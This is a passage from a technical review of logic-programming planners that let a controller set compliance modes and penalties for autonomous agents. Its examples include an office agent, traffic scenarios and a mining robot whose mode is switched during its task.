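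| Permit commissions | Always meets them | Meets them if it can |
| Best effort | Meets them if it can | Meets them if it can |
| Utilitarian | Ignores them | Ignores them |

A search robot set to permit omissions might skip a report it was obliged to send, but it would never enter a room it was obliged to stay out of. An agent in the "utilitarian" mode behaves like an AIA agent with no norms. The name is misleading, since the agent doesn't weigh anyone's welfare.

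The two lists give thirty combinations. Meyer and Inclezan work through three of them in examples that all concern permissions, so the only evidence for the obligation modes is their definitions.

### Alice, Bob and the closed door

In the examples, an agent called Alice has to greet Bob. The office has four rooms in a row, with Alice in the first and Bob in the last. She knows a four-step plan to go through three doors and then greet him. The table shows what she does in each situation under three settings: both modes on best effort, both on utilitarian, and permissions on paranoid with obligations on subordinate.

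| Situation | Paranoid | Best effort | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| The norms permit every action | Greets Bob | Greets Bob | Greets Bob |
| Bob turns out to be busy | Knocks first, then greets him | Knocks first, then greets him | Greets him without knocking |
| Bob turns out to be busy and is her supervisor | Waits | Greets him | Greets him |
| Bob is free but his room is a private office | Drops the goal at the outset | Goes in and greets him | Goes in and greets him |

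The norms permit Alice to greet someone who is free, or someone who is busy if she has knocked. She sets out believing that Bob is free. She also knows a longer plan that includes a knock, but both plans are fully permitted, so she takes the shorter one. From the third room she sees Bob working and infers that he started a moment ago. No norm now covers greeting him without a knock, so the rest of her plan has become underspecified. Paranoid Alice and best-effort Alice both switch to a new plan with a knock, so someone watching could not tell which mode she was in. The modes would differ only if she had no way to knock, in which case best-effort Alice would greet Bob anyway.

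If Bob is also Alice's supervisor, a strict norm forbids her to greet him while he is busy. Knocking no longer helps, because the permission it gives is now defeasible and the prohibition overrides it. Paranoid Alice finds no acceptable plan and waits for something to change, such as Bob finishing his work. Best-effort Alice greets him, using both waivers. Utilitarian Alice also greets him, but her plan contains no waivers. A reader can see from the best-effort plan which action broke the norms, while the utilitarian plan looks the same as it would if nothing were forbidden.

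In the last situation, all actions are normally permitted, but entering someone's private office is normally prohibited, and a preference gives the prohibition priority. Paranoid Alice drops the goal before she leaves her room because the office was private from the start, so she can foresee the problem.

This example also shows the danger of ambiguous norms. Meyer and Inclezan note that without the preference, the agent can choose either norm. Alice could then walk into the office even if her controller had chosen paranoid, the strictest setting, because the solver accepts any answer set that reaches the goal and would find one in which the norms permit her to enter.

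### Limits of the threshold

When the agent plans, it counts all its past actions as compliant, even those that broke a norm. Meyer and Inclezan chose this so that an agent that once had no choice but to break a norm can go back to complying. If past breaches counted, the markers would stay off, and every later plan would be non-compliant too. But the agent then ignores how often it has broken its norms. If best-effort Alice interrupts her supervisor ten times in one day, she plans the tenth interruption as though it were the first. Her controller could still find the earlier nine by checking her recorded actions against the norms. Glaze and Inclezan later judged each past action by the mode in force when the agent did it.

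APIA grades plans coarsely. A plan with one forbidden step gets the same grade as a plan with ten. In the modes that minimize waivers, the agent does prefer a plan with one underspecified step to a plan with two, but a subordinate agent treats those plans as equal. No mode accounts for how serious a breach is. Greeting a busy supervisor and walking into a burning room each require the same two waivers. Meyer and Inclezan suggest ranking plans by how many actions of each class they contain, and Inclezan and her co-authors later developed finer rankings.

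Best effort also ignores how much compliance hinders the task. A search robot in this mode would take any permitted detour around a burning room, however long, if it could still reach the injured person. If there were no such detour, it would break any norm that prevented it from reaching them. No mode lets a controller have the robot break minor norms to save time but never break serious ones.

The separate obligation modes could partly get around this, though Meyer and Inclezan don't propose it. The norm-writer could express serious prohibitions as obligations to refrain and minor ones as missing permissions. A controller could then choose best effort for permissions and subordinate for obligations, and the robot would break only the minor norms. The serious norms would still not be hard limits, because the same controller could also loosen the obligation mode.

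Meyer and Inclezan left mid-task mode switching to future work. Glaze and Inclezan later criticised APIA because its controller cannot easily set or change the mode. The controller needs only two options on the command that starts the program to set the mode, so the criticism applies mainly to changing it. To do that, the controller would have to stop the agent and start again.

The controller can withdraw a goal and select another while the agent is running. If paranoid Alice were waiting outside her supervisor's office, the controller could replace the goal of greeting Bob compliantly with the plain goal of greeting him, and the design implies that she would then go in. But the plain goal has no compliance condition, so she would also disregard every other norm on the way.

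## Compliance modes as ranked measures and penalties

An APIA controller decides which kinds of action the agent may take, but can't easily set whether a short plan matters more than a compliant one. In 2023 Charles Harders and Daniela Inclezan published a planner with three compliance modes that set this priority. As Tummala and Inclezan describe them, the Safe and Normal modes both exclude plans with forbidden actions. A Safe agent then looks for the plan with the largest share of expressly permitted actions and, if several tie, takes the shortest. A Normal agent looks for the shortest plan and uses the share of permitted actions to break ties. A Risky agent takes the shortest plan regardless of the norms, though it doesn't try to break them.

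Harders and Inclezan wrote these modes directly in the solver's code. Two later designs built on their planner. One is a small language in which a controller defines a mode by ranking measures of a plan. The other attaches a penalty to each norm so the planner can distinguish minor breaches from serious ones.

### A language for defining modes

Inclezan and colleagues call their language the Behavior Mode Specification Language. It offers nine measures of a plan:

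- l is the plan's length in steps.
- n_sa, n_ua and n_na are the numbers of expressly permitted, underspecified and forbidden actions.
- p_sa, p_ua and p_na are the same three numbers as shares of the plan's length.
- n_no is the number of times the agent breaches an obligation.
- n_ma is the number of actions on which the norms conflict, for instance by both requiring and forbidding the action.

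A controller can put a bound on any measure, such as n_na = 0, and the solver discards every plan outside the bound. The controller can also rank measures, with < meaning "comes before". With "maximize p_sa < minimize l", the solver finds the plans with the largest share of permitted actions and picks the shortest of them. Length only breaks ties, so the agent would accept a plan of any length to gain one percentage point of permitted actions. If the controller leaves two measures unranked, the program puts them in dictionary order.

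The language comes with five modes:

| Mode | Bounds | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Paranoid | n_na = 0, n_ua = 0, n_no = 0, n_ma = 0 | minimize l |
| Cautious | n_na = 0, n_no = 0 | maximize p_sa < minimize n_ma < minimize l |
| Pragmatic | n_na = 0, n_no = 0 | minimize l < maximize p_sa < minimize n_ma |
| Lazy | n_no = 0 | minimize p_na < minimize l < maximize p_sa |
| Non-conforming | None | minimize l |

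The cautious, pragmatic and non-conforming modes closely match Safe, Normal and Risky. Paranoid is stricter than any of those three, and lazy falls between pragmatic and non-conforming.

Despite its name, a lazy agent first minimizes the share of forbidden actions in its plan, so if any plan avoids them altogether, it takes such a plan however long it is. Among those plans it chooses the shortest, as a pragmatic agent does. The two modes therefore produce plans of the same length unless every plan that meets the agent's obligations includes a forbidden action. In that case the pragmatic agent has no plan, while the lazy agent follows a plan that includes forbidden actions.

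The lazy agent also meets its obligations without exception, so the wording of the norms matters a great deal. In the building that Inclezan and colleagues used for their tests, the fire norm is an obligation not to enter a burning room, while the contamination norm withholds permission to enter a contaminated one. A lazy robot might therefore walk into a contaminated room to reach an injured person, but would never walk into a burning one. This difference comes from the wording rather than the dangers themselves, so a controller who wanted the robot to treat both dangers alike would have to ask the norm-writer to reword one of the norms, or define a new mode.

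The measure of conflicts has no effect in the built-in modes. Inclezan and colleagues count an action as a conflict only if the agent performs it and it is either required but forbidden, or permitted but subject to an obligation to refrain. Performing such an action breaks a prohibition or an obligation, and the bounds in these modes already exclude both. Although the paper describes cautious and pragmatic agents as willing to accept some actions on which the norms conflict, an agent in either mode that is obliged to do something forbidden has no acceptable plan and must avoid getting into that situation.

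### Four routes through six rooms

Inclezan and colleagues illustrate the modes with a robot that has to get from room 1 to room 3 of a six-room building. They compare four routes:

| Route | Rooms entered | Steps | Status under the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6, 3 | 4 | All steps expressly permitted |
| B | 4, 5, 2, 3 | 4 | Three steps permitted, one underspecified |
| C | 2, 3 | 2 | Nothing forbidden, but not every step permitted |
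| D | 2, 5, 6, 3 | 4 | Going from room 2 to room 5 is forbidden |

The five modes produce only two different routes. A paranoid robot takes route A because it is the only route made up entirely of permitted steps. A cautious robot also takes route A because it has the largest share of permitted steps. Pragmatic and lazy robots take route C because it is the shortest route without a forbidden step. A non-conforming robot also takes route C because it is the shortest route overall.

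Locking room 6 would rule out routes A and D, and more of the modes would then lead to different choices. The paranoid robot would have no acceptable route among the four. The pragmatic, lazy and non-conforming robots would still take route C. The cautious robot would take route B, because three quarters of its steps are permitted, compared with at most half of the steps on route C. Yet route C might contain only one underspecified step, the same number as route B, since one step is half of route C's two steps but only a quarter of route B's four. The cautious robot would therefore walk twice as far without necessarily taking fewer underspecified steps.

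### The traffic and rooms experiments

Inclezan and colleagues then tested all five modes on eleven driving problems in a town with a street grid. The norms covered traffic lights, stop signs, speed limits, school buses and pedestrians. For instance, the car had to stop if pedestrians were crossing, and on streets with a limit below 55 mph, it normally could not exceed the limit by more than 5 mph.

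In paranoid mode, the agent found no plan in any of the eleven scenarios. Traffic norms are mostly prohibitions, so they tend to leave ordinary stretches of driving underspecified, and a single such stretch rules out a paranoid plan. Inclezan and colleagues expect the same in most domains, but think the mode would suit high-security settings where someone has written down everything that is allowed.

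Cautious, pragmatic and lazy plans had the same length in every scenario. Non-conforming plans were shorter in nine of the eleven scenarios, usually by one step. The largest difference was in the last scenario, where the car needed nine steps if it complied and six if it did not. That scenario also took the longest to solve, on average about 30 seconds for the cautious planner and about 6.5 seconds for the non-conforming planner.

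Some of the compliant plans had the car driving at 5 mph on a street with a 25 mph limit. Inclezan and colleagues point out that on a real street this would cause traffic jams and might provoke other drivers into doing something dangerous. The planner could produce such plans because it measured a plan by its number of steps, and driving down one street is one step at any speed. Unless the norms treat the two speeds differently, a plan at 5 mph ties with a plan at 25 mph, and the solver may return either.

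They used the same five modes in the building with locked doors, fires and contaminated rooms. They chose five of the fourteen scenarios to show how the modes differ, and the table gives the lengths of the best plans in those five.

| Scenario | Cautious | Pragmatic | Non-conforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 14 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The difference between the pragmatic and non-conforming columns is the number of extra steps needed to obey the norms, which is five in scenario 5. The difference between the cautious and pragmatic columns is the number of extra steps that result from preferring express permission to the mere absence of a ban. In scenario 8 the shortest plan already complied with the norms, so the pragmatic robot took no extra steps, but the cautious robot took six.

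It made this detour to unlock a door, an action the norms expressly permitted. Inclezan and colleagues compare the robot to someone looking for a reward for good behavior. The ranking explains the detour, because adding permitted steps raises a plan's score even though any underspecified steps remain. A plan with one permitted step out of four scores 25 percent, and the same plan with six more permitted steps scores 70 percent. The planner's limit on the number of steps may be all that stops the agent from adding more.

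Lazy agents have the same problem with forbidden actions. One forbidden action is 25 percent of a four-step plan, while two are only 20 percent of a ten-step plan, so a lazy agent that had to choose between these plans would pick the one with two forbidden actions. A controller could prevent this by replacing the percentages with the numbers n_ua and n_na, which are already in the language and which extra permitted steps do not lower.

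Inclezan and colleagues thought the pragmatic mode was closest to how people generally behave, but they did not compare the plans with people's plans. They still want to keep the cautious mode to simulate people who go to unnecessary lengths to stay within the rules.

The language is more flexible than APIA's fixed list of modes. For example, a controller could write n_na ≤ 1 to allow the robot a single forbidden action. But that action could be using its badge a fourth time or entering a contaminated room, and the ranking would treat these as equal. To distinguish them, the planner needs information about how serious each breach is.

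### Penalties for particular norms

Tummala (2023), in *Penalization Framework For Autonomous Agents Using Answer Set Programming*, first sketched the scale from 1 to 3 and the exception for emergencies. Tummala left open how to handle actions with no specified penalty and whether to disable an agent automatically once its penalties reach some maximum.

In the version published in 2025, Tummala and Inclezan extend AOPL with a statement of the form "penalty(r, p) if condition", where r is the label of a norm and p is a number of points. For example, the norm r6(L) obliges a car to stop when pedestrians are crossing at location L, and penalty(r6(L), 3) sets a penalty of three points for breaching it. A norm can also have several penalties for different degrees of breach. Speeding on a street with a limit below 55 mph incurs one point if the car is less than 10 mph over the limit, two points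 at 10 to 19 mph over, and three points at 20 mph or more over.

At each step of a plan, the program works out which norms apply and adds up the penalties for those the agent breaks, whether by doing something forbidden, doing something it was obliged to refrain from, or omitting something required. One action can therefore incur several penalties. A car that speeds into a street marked "Do not enter" is penalized for both breaches, whereas the older framework would have counted one non-compliant action. If the norm-writer forgets to give a norm a penalty, breaking it adds nothing to the total, so the question Tummala raised about a default still matters.

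Summing the points also means that minor breaches can outweigh a serious one. Passing a stopped school bus originally added three points on this scale, so an agent minimizing its total would pass the bus rather than exceed the speed limit slightly on four streets. The same can happen in Merhout and Inclezan's nurse scheduler, where understaffing a shift adds five points plus one for each missing nurse, and ignoring a nurse's preference adds three. They penalized understaffing more heavily because it threatens the hospital's operations more. But putting one nurse on a night shift that needs three adds seven points, while overriding three preferences adds nine, so a scheduler that minimizes the total would leave the shift two nurses short.

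Tummala and Inclezan say that their scale from 1 to 3 is only for illustration, and that experts in ethics and traffic regulation should set the real values.

### Emergency and non-emergency modes

Tummala and Inclezan also replace the length of a plan with the time it takes. Driving from one location to the next takes 5 units of time at more than 55 mph, 10 units at 36 to 55 mph, and 15 units at 35 mph or less. Stopping takes 2 units.

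The controller sets the mode by adding one word to the program. With "emergency", the program ranks time above penalties, and "non_emergency" reverses the order. The lower-ranked measure only breaks ties. As long as the norms are consistent and unambiguous, the program always finds the best plan for the chosen mode.

In their main example, a car has to get from location 6 to location 10. The direct route passes a "Do not enter" sign, and on the other route a school bus has stopped. In emergency mode the car takes the direct route:

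| Street | Speed limit | Car's speed | Time | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 15 mph | 45 mph | 10 | 6 (3 for the sign, 3 for speeding) |
| 8 to 7 | 45 mph | 85 mph | 5 | 3 |
| 7 to 9 | 15 mph | 45 mph | 10 | 3 |
| 9 to 10 | 25 mph | 85 mph | 5 | 3 |
| Total | | | 30 | 15 |

In non-emergency mode the car goes the long way round through locations 11, 12, 14 and 13, and waits at location 14 for the school bus. The trip takes 67 units of time and incurs no penalty.

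Neither mode would select a compromise that a human driver might find sensible, which is to take the direct route and ignore the sign but keep to the speed limits. By Tummala and Inclezan's figures, this plan would take 15 + 10 + 15 + 15 = 55 units and incur three penalty points. Emergency mode rules it out because another plan takes only 30 units, and non-emergency mode rules it out because another plan incurs no penalty points.

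### Better plans, and how long they take to find

Tummala and Inclezan compared their planner with the 2023 planner on thirteen traffic scenarios and the fourteen room layouts. The two planners usually sent the car along the same streets but at different speeds. Under the older framework, a Risky agent might drive far above the limit or very slowly, because it counted only steps. The new planner avoids unnecessarily slow driving because it counts time in both modes, and it avoids excessive speeding because penalties rise with speed.

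They report that a non-emergency car now keeps close to the speed limit, which would solve the problem of driving at 5 mph in a 25 mph zone. But their time units do not guarantee this. Driving at 5 mph and at 25 mph both take 15 units and incur no penalty, because both speeds fall in the band up to 35 mph, so the planner may choose either. The same happens at high speeds. On a street with a 45 mph limit, driving at 65 mph and at 85 mph both take 5 units and incur a three-point penalty, so an emergency car may choose 85 mph even though it saves no time units. Calculating the time from the distance and speed would separate the slow speeds, and adding penalty levels above three points would help separate the fast ones.

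In the building, the new planner took less than half a second per layout, while the older one took two to four seconds. Tummala and Inclezan think the older planner was slower there because it calculated percentages. In traffic the older planner was quicker, usually finishing in less than two seconds, while the new one took about four or five seconds on the first ten scenarios and 12 to 19 on the last three. The new planner has to choose a speed for every street as well as a route, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With eight speeds instead of six, one of the first ten scenarios took almost 14 seconds.

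They then changed the program to skip norms about actions that were physically impossible at the time, such as stopping at a location where the car was not. This cut the times to roughly three seconds for the first ten scenarios and between four and a half and six seconds for the last three. A car at 25 mph covers more than 30 metres in three seconds, so the planner could choose a route before the car sets off but could not respond to a child running into the road.

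### How much a minute is worth in an emergency

In emergency mode, the car in the main example accepts twelve extra penalty points to finish 25 units sooner than it would on the direct route at legal speeds, but it would accept twelve, or even a hundred, to finish one unit sooner. In non-emergency mode, it goes to the opposite extreme and would drive around all day to avoid a single point. The penalties the experts set therefore matter a great deal in non-emergency mode, but in emergency mode they only help the car choose between equally fast plans.

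A planner could instead give each point a price in time, in the way that the disaster-response agent of Shams and colleagues subtracts penalties from the value of its goals. Suppose a point is worth k units of time and the car minimizes time plus k times the penalty. The three plans then score as follows:

| Plan | Time | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route, speeding | 30 | 15 | 30 + 15k |
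| Direct route, legal speeds | 55 | 3 | 55 + 3k |
| Long way round | 67 | 0 | 67 |

The speeding plan has the lowest score if k is below about 2.1, driving past the "Do not enter" sign at a legal speed does if k is between that value and 4, and the long way round does if k is above 4. Tummala and Inclezan's solver could calculate these scores, since it adds up quantities with the same priority, but somebody would have to choose k, and it is hard to say how many seconds a broken traffic rule is worth. Ranking time above penalties avoids that choice, because the solver then prefers a plan that saves even one second, however many penalty points it adds.

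Tummala and Inclezan suggest another mode that needs no exchange rate. The controller sets a maximum total time, and the planner looks for the lowest-penalty plan that stays within it. From the three plans in the table, the planner would choose the long way round with a limit of 70 units, the direct route at legal speeds with a limit of 60, and the speeding plan with a limit of 30. This suits an operator who knows that a patient must reach hospital within a certain time, because the car then breaks no more norms than it needs to. It is less useful when every minute improves the patient's chances, because the mode does not favour plans that arrive before the limit. If the controller sets the limit too low, no plan will meet it.

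Researchers on self-driving cars have looked for a compromise between adding up all penalties and ranking all rules strictly. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes rulebooks, in which a designer can rank some rules above others and leave the rest equal or unranked. For example, avoiding a collision ranks above using the turn signals correctly. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks a more important rule less badly.

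*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) uses rulebooks to test self-driving software against 19 objectives. It turns a rulebook into a single score by giving each objective a weight of 2 to the power m, where m is the number of objectives below it. In an example with four objectives, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1, so a collision, with a weight of 8, counts for more than breaking the other three together. Weights like these would keep slight speeding on several streets from outweighing the school bus if the program counted each norm once. But Tummala and Inclezan's program counts every step at which the car breaks a norm, so a long enough series of small breaches would still outweigh it.

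### A hard limit for pedestrians and school buses

The most worrying consequence of putting time first concerns people. In one of Tummala and Inclezan's test scenarios, a car has to get from location 6 to location 4 while pedestrians are crossing at location 5. If driving through the crossing costs only the original three points, the plans compare like this:

| Plan | Time | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
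| Drive to 5 at 85 mph, then through the crossing to 4 at 45 mph | 5 + 10 = 15 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 |
| Drive to 5 at 85 mph, stop for the pedestrians, then drive to 4 at 45 mph | 5 + 2 + 10 = 17 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

An emergency car that followed the ranking would drive at the pedestrians to save two units of time. Raising the penalty to 50 points or even a million would not change its choice, because in this mode the solver compares penalties only when the times are equal.

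Tummala and Inclezan therefore give the norms on pedestrians and school buses a special high penalty, 50 points in their example, and add a constraint that discards every plan that incurs it. With this constraint, the emergency car stops at the crossing and takes 17 units. The number 50 serves only as a label here, since plans that incur it are never compared.

In six of the thirteen traffic scenarios, the emergency plan had more steps than the Risky plan from the older framework, because only the emergency plan stopped for people. More steps did not always mean more time. In the pedestrian scenario, the Risky agent drove to location 5 at 65 mph and then through the crossing at 15 mph. By the new planner's figures, those two steps would take 20 units, three more than the emergency plan.

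The limit applies only to actions that the marked norms cover. The emergency car still approaches an occupied crossing at 85 mph on a 25 mph street, and the planner assumes that it will stop in time. Speeding towards pedestrians carries the same three-point penalty as speeding on an empty road. To prevent this, a designer would have to write a separate norm about speed near crossings and mark it with the high penalty too.

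If the controller replaced the constraint with the softer instruction to minimize harm, the car would rank harm to people first, time second and ordinary penalties third. It would still stop for the pedestrians at location 5, because a harmless plan exists. The two versions differ only when no plan is harmless. The car would then have no plan under the constraint, which may be no safer if it is already moving, but under the softer instruction it would choose the plan with the fewest harmful breaches.

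Both versions require the planner to know exactly where pedestrians will be and when. On a real street, a car always has some chance of hitting someone. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes this as a well-known difficulty with strict rankings: a robot whose highest rule is "do not kill", taken literally, might refuse to fetch a coffee by car because any drive could end in a fatal accident. A designer could avoid this by forbidding only plans whose risk to people exceeds some threshold, but someone would then have to set the threshold and decide whether it should be higher in an emergency.

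## A mining robot whose mode is switched during the task

In the planners described so far, the controller picks a compliance mode before the agent starts and has to restart the agent to change it. Sean Glaze and Daniela Inclezan built an architecture without that restriction, published in the *Proceedings of the 40th International Conference on Logic Programming* (Cabalar, Fabiano and colleagues, 2025). It simulates an agent whose controller switches its mode at a chosen step, and the agent then replans the rest of the task. They adapted the modes from Harders and Inclezan's planner, in which Safe and Normal agents avoid forbidden actions and Risky agents ignore the norms.

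Only the controller switches modes in the published version. Inclezan and colleagues write that in an earlier version, from Glaze's master's thesis, the agent could also switch modes itself.

### The mine and its norms

The main example is a robot in a mine with nine locations in a 3 by 3 grid. Each location has a low, medium or high risk. The mine holds gold, silver and iron, each at a different location, and the robot's goal is to collect all three. At each step it can move to a neighbouring location, collect an ore or wait.

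One norm applies by default: the robot must collect the gold first, then the silver, then the iron. Glaze and Inclezan write it as two statements in AOPL:

- obl(¬collect(silver)) if ¬has_ore(gold)
- obl(¬collect(iron)) if ¬has_ore(silver)

The Safe and Normal modes each add norms about risk:

| Mode | Locations the robot may move into | Order of the ores |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Low risk only | Keeps to it |
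| Normal | Low or medium risk | Keeps to it |
| Risky | Any | Ignores it |

The mode therefore also determines which norms apply, whereas in the earlier planners every mode used the same norms and differed only in how the agent ranked its plans. Switching this robot from Safe to Normal changes the ranking and lifts the ban on medium-risk locations. The robot can then enter one without breaking a norm, though the same move a step earlier would have broken one. Someone reviewing the robot's actions later would need to know which mode was in force at each step to tell whether a move broke a norm.

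### Four plans for the same three ores

In the scenario that Glaze and Inclezan work through, the robot starts in the centre of the grid:

| 0: gold | 1: iron | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4: start | 5 |
| 6 | 7: silver | 8 |

They compare the plans for the three modes with a plan in which the controller switches modes twice. Steps are numbered from 0, and collecting an ore takes one step.

| Mode | Route | Actions |
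|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4, 1, 0 (gold), 1, 2, 5, 8, 7 (silver), 8, 5, 2, 1 (iron) | 14 |
| Normal | 4, 1, 0 (gold), 3, 6, 7 (silver), 6, 3, 0, 1 (iron) | 12 |
| Risky | 4, 7 (silver), 4, 1 (iron), 0 (gold) | 7 |
| Safe, then Normal from step 3, then Risky from step 7 | 4, 1, 0 (gold), 3, 6, 7 (silver), 4, 1 (iron) | 10 |

The Safe robot has to avoid location 3, which is not low-risk, so it goes round the other side of the grid to reach the silver and takes two more steps than the Normal robot. Neither robot returns to location 4, in the centre, although that would be the quickest way from the silver to the iron, so location 4 must be high-risk. The robot can start there because the norms only restrict the locations it moves into.

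On the way back from the silver, the Normal robot goes through locations 6, 3 and 0. The Safe robot returns through 8, 5 and 2, a route that is just as short and entirely low-risk. The Normal robot gains nothing by entering location 3 again, but once the mode permits medium-risk locations, its ranking doesn't penalize them. A controller who switched to Normal to save time on the way to the silver would also have accepted a needless risk on the way back.

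The Risky robot breaks the ore norm once, by taking the silver before it has any gold. It also takes the iron out of order, before the gold, but the second AOPL statement only requires it to have silver first.

The plan with two switches keeps the ores in order even though the robot spends its last three steps in Risky mode, because only the iron is left to collect by then. Collecting the ores in order takes at least ten steps on this grid, even if the robot may go anywhere. The norms on risk therefore add four steps for the Safe robot and two for the Normal robot, and the norm on order adds three more. Risky mode removes both kinds of norm at once, so a controller who wanted to lift the limits on risk from the start but keep the order would need a fourth mode. Glaze and Inclezan expect designers to tailor the modes to each domain, so a designer could add one, but the controller would need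 it before the emergency. The three modes also don't include a hard limit like the one that protects pedestrians in Tummala and Inclezan's planner.

### What happens if the switch comes a step late

The first switch in the example, from Safe to Normal, happens at step 3. The Safe and Normal plans have the same first three actions, so the robot loses nothing by starting in the stricter mode. If it then stayed in Normal, it would finish in 12 steps, the same number as if it had started in that mode.

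If the controller switched one step later, at step 4, the robot would already have started the long way round and would be back at location 1. From there the silver is four moves away by either side of the grid, and the robot would need 14 steps in total, the same as if it had stayed in Safe mode.

A controller in a greater hurry could switch the robot straight from Safe to Risky at step 3. The robot would then pick up the iron on its way to the silver, breaking the ore norm once by collecting iron without silver. With no further switch, it would finish in eight steps, compared with 12 if the controller chose Normal at step 3 and seven if the robot had been in Risky mode from the start.

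### Three design decisions

Glaze and Inclezan had to settle how a switch affects the robot's plan, its past actions and its expectations.

The agent makes a new plan from the step at which the switch takes effect, rather than keeping the old plan and repairing the parts that no longer suit the mode. Repair could be enough when the controller tightens the mode, since the agent would only have to replace the steps that are now forbidden. It would not help much when the controller loosens the mode, because the old plan would still comply and the agent would have no reason to look for a shorter one.

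The agent remembers which mode it was in at each step and judges each past action by that mode. Suppose the robot starts in Risky mode and takes the silver first, and the controller then switches it to Safe at step 2. Safe mode rules out any plan that breaches an obligation. If the program applied Safe mode to the whole plan, taking the silver would rule out every continuation, and the robot would have no acceptable plan. Because the program applies Safe mode only to the later steps, the robot can go round through locations 8, 5 and 2, collect the iron and then the gold, and finish in nine steps.

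Meyer and Inclezan's APIA avoids the same problem by treating all past actions as compliant. Glaze and Inclezan's rule keeps more information, since a controller can still see which mode each action was meant to satisfy. They compare it to how new laws do not apply to past conduct. The comparison fits the norms on risk, which take effect with the mode. It fits the ore norm less well, because that norm was in force from the beginning. The robot was already breaching it when it took the silver first, although Risky mode allowed the breach.

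By design, the agent does not know that its mode may change, so the Safe robot starts the long detour at step 3 no matter how soon the controller intends to loosen the mode. A robot that expected the switch might have waited beside the gold for one step and avoided the detour, but an agent that plans around its controller's decisions can cause other problems.

### Subgoals and waiting

An agent that doesn't know its mode will be switched may face a goal that it can't reach in its current mode. The older planner couldn't handle this. According to Inclezan and colleagues, a plan had to reach the whole goal within a fixed number of steps, and the agent could wait only after reaching it. A Safe robot that could reach the gold but not the silver would therefore have no plan, so it wouldn't even fetch the gold.

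Glaze and Inclezan therefore divided the goal into subgoals, one for each ore. In all three modes, the robot's first priority is the number of subgoals it achieves, so it collects as many ores as its mode allows and then waits. The subgoals count equally. If a Safe robot could collect either the gold alone or both the gold and the silver, it would collect both, however long the route.

In their ninth scenario, the robot starts in a low-risk part of the grid that also contains the gold, and the silver is next to the gold at a medium-risk location. A Safe robot collects the gold and then waits indefinitely. A Normal robot also collects the silver before waiting, since only a Risky robot can complete the task. If the controller switches the robot to Normal at step 2 and to Risky at step 4, it never waits. If the switches come at steps 3 and 6, it waits for one step in Safe mode and one in Normal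 mode.

When the robot waits, the controller can tell that the robot can do nothing more in its current mode, but not which norm is blocking it or whether the next looser mode would be enough. The robot also waits once it has collected all three ores, so the controller has to check the ores as well.

The solver also uses waiting to find the shortest plan, by maximizing the number of waits. The program plans for a fixed number of steps and must fill each one with an action, so a shorter plan leaves more steps for waiting. If the limit were 20 steps, a plan that needs 12 actions would end with eight waits, and one that needs 14 would end with six.

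For this to work, the waits have to come at the end, so a constraint forbids the robot from waiting and then doing something else. The constraint covers only waits since the latest switch, so the robot in the ninth scenario can start moving again when its mode changes. Within a single mode, however, a robot can never plan to pause and then continue, so one in a burning building could not plan to wait two steps for a fire to go out and then cross the room.

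### The printed ranking for the Normal mode

Each mode ranks up to four measures, and the solver maximizes all of them. In the order that Glaze and Inclezan print, they are:

| Priority | Safe | Normal | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subgoals reached | Subgoals reached | Subgoals reached |
| 2 | Share of expressly permitted actions | Number of waits | Number of waits |
| 3 | Share of underspecified actions | Share of underspecified actions | None |
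| 4 | Number of waits | Share of expressly permitted actions | None |

The Safe column matches the mode's definition, but the Normal column does not. Between plans of equal length, a Normal agent is supposed to prefer expressly permitted actions, but the printed ranking puts underspecified actions above them. Suppose two four-step plans reach the same subgoals and include no forbidden actions. The norms expressly permit every step of the first plan, but they permit only one step of the second and don't mention the other three. The agent should choose the first plan according to the definition, but it would choose the second under the printed ranking because 75 percent of that plan's steps are underspecified. When a plan contains no forbidden actions, a larger share of underspecified actions means a smaller share of permitted ones, so the ranking reverses the preference the definition requires.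 Swapping the last two lines would correct it.

The mistake has no effect in the mine. Its norms are all obligations to refrain, so no action is expressly permitted and every action is underspecified. Plans of the same length therefore tie on both shares, and the Safe and Normal rankings both favor collecting the most ores in the fewest steps. The two robots take different routes only because they have different norms about risk. The mining example is therefore a good test of changing an agent's norms during a task, but not of changing how it ranks its plans.

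The mistake could matter in other domains. The constraints could matter too, because Glaze and Inclezan mention only one, which stops Safe and Normal agents from breaching obligations. Harders and Inclezan's Safe mode also has a constraint against actions the norms don't permit. If the program lacked that second constraint, a Normal robot could take a short cut through a contaminated room, because the norm on those rooms denies permission but doesn't impose an obligation.

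### How the program carries out a switch

The architecture consists of a set of logical rules for the solver and a Python program that runs the solver once for each mode. The rules come in five parts:

- The domain: the locations and ores, the actions, and what each action changes.
- The scenario: where the robot and the ores are at step 0, and how risky each location is.
- The norms that apply in every mode.
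- The mode, with its extra norms, its ranking and the general rules for planning.
- What Glaze and Inclezan call learned information, which describes everything that happened before the latest switch.

The Python program receives a scenario, an initial mode and a list of switches with the step at which each takes effect. It then goes through the following steps:

1. It sets a number, n1, to the step at which the current mode begins. This is 0 for the initial mode.
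2. It joins the five parts into one program for the solver.
3. It writes that program to a temporary file.
4. It opens the solver and loads the file.
5. It runs the solver and collects the statements that describe the resulting plan.
6. If there is another switch, it saves the statements about the steps before it as learned information and returns to the first step.

For the plan with two switches, the solver runs three times, with n1 set to 0, 3 and 7. The first run produces the full Safe plan of 14 actions. The program keeps steps 0 to 2, in which the robot reaches and collects the gold, and discards the rest. In the second run, those three steps are facts, like the position of the silver, and the rule that makes the solver choose an action applies only from step 3 onward, so the solver can't revise them to suit the new mode. The third run treats steps 0 to 6 in the same way and plans only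 the last three steps.

This also keeps upcoming mode switches hidden from the agent. The Python program has the full list from the start, but the rules for each run contain only the current mode.

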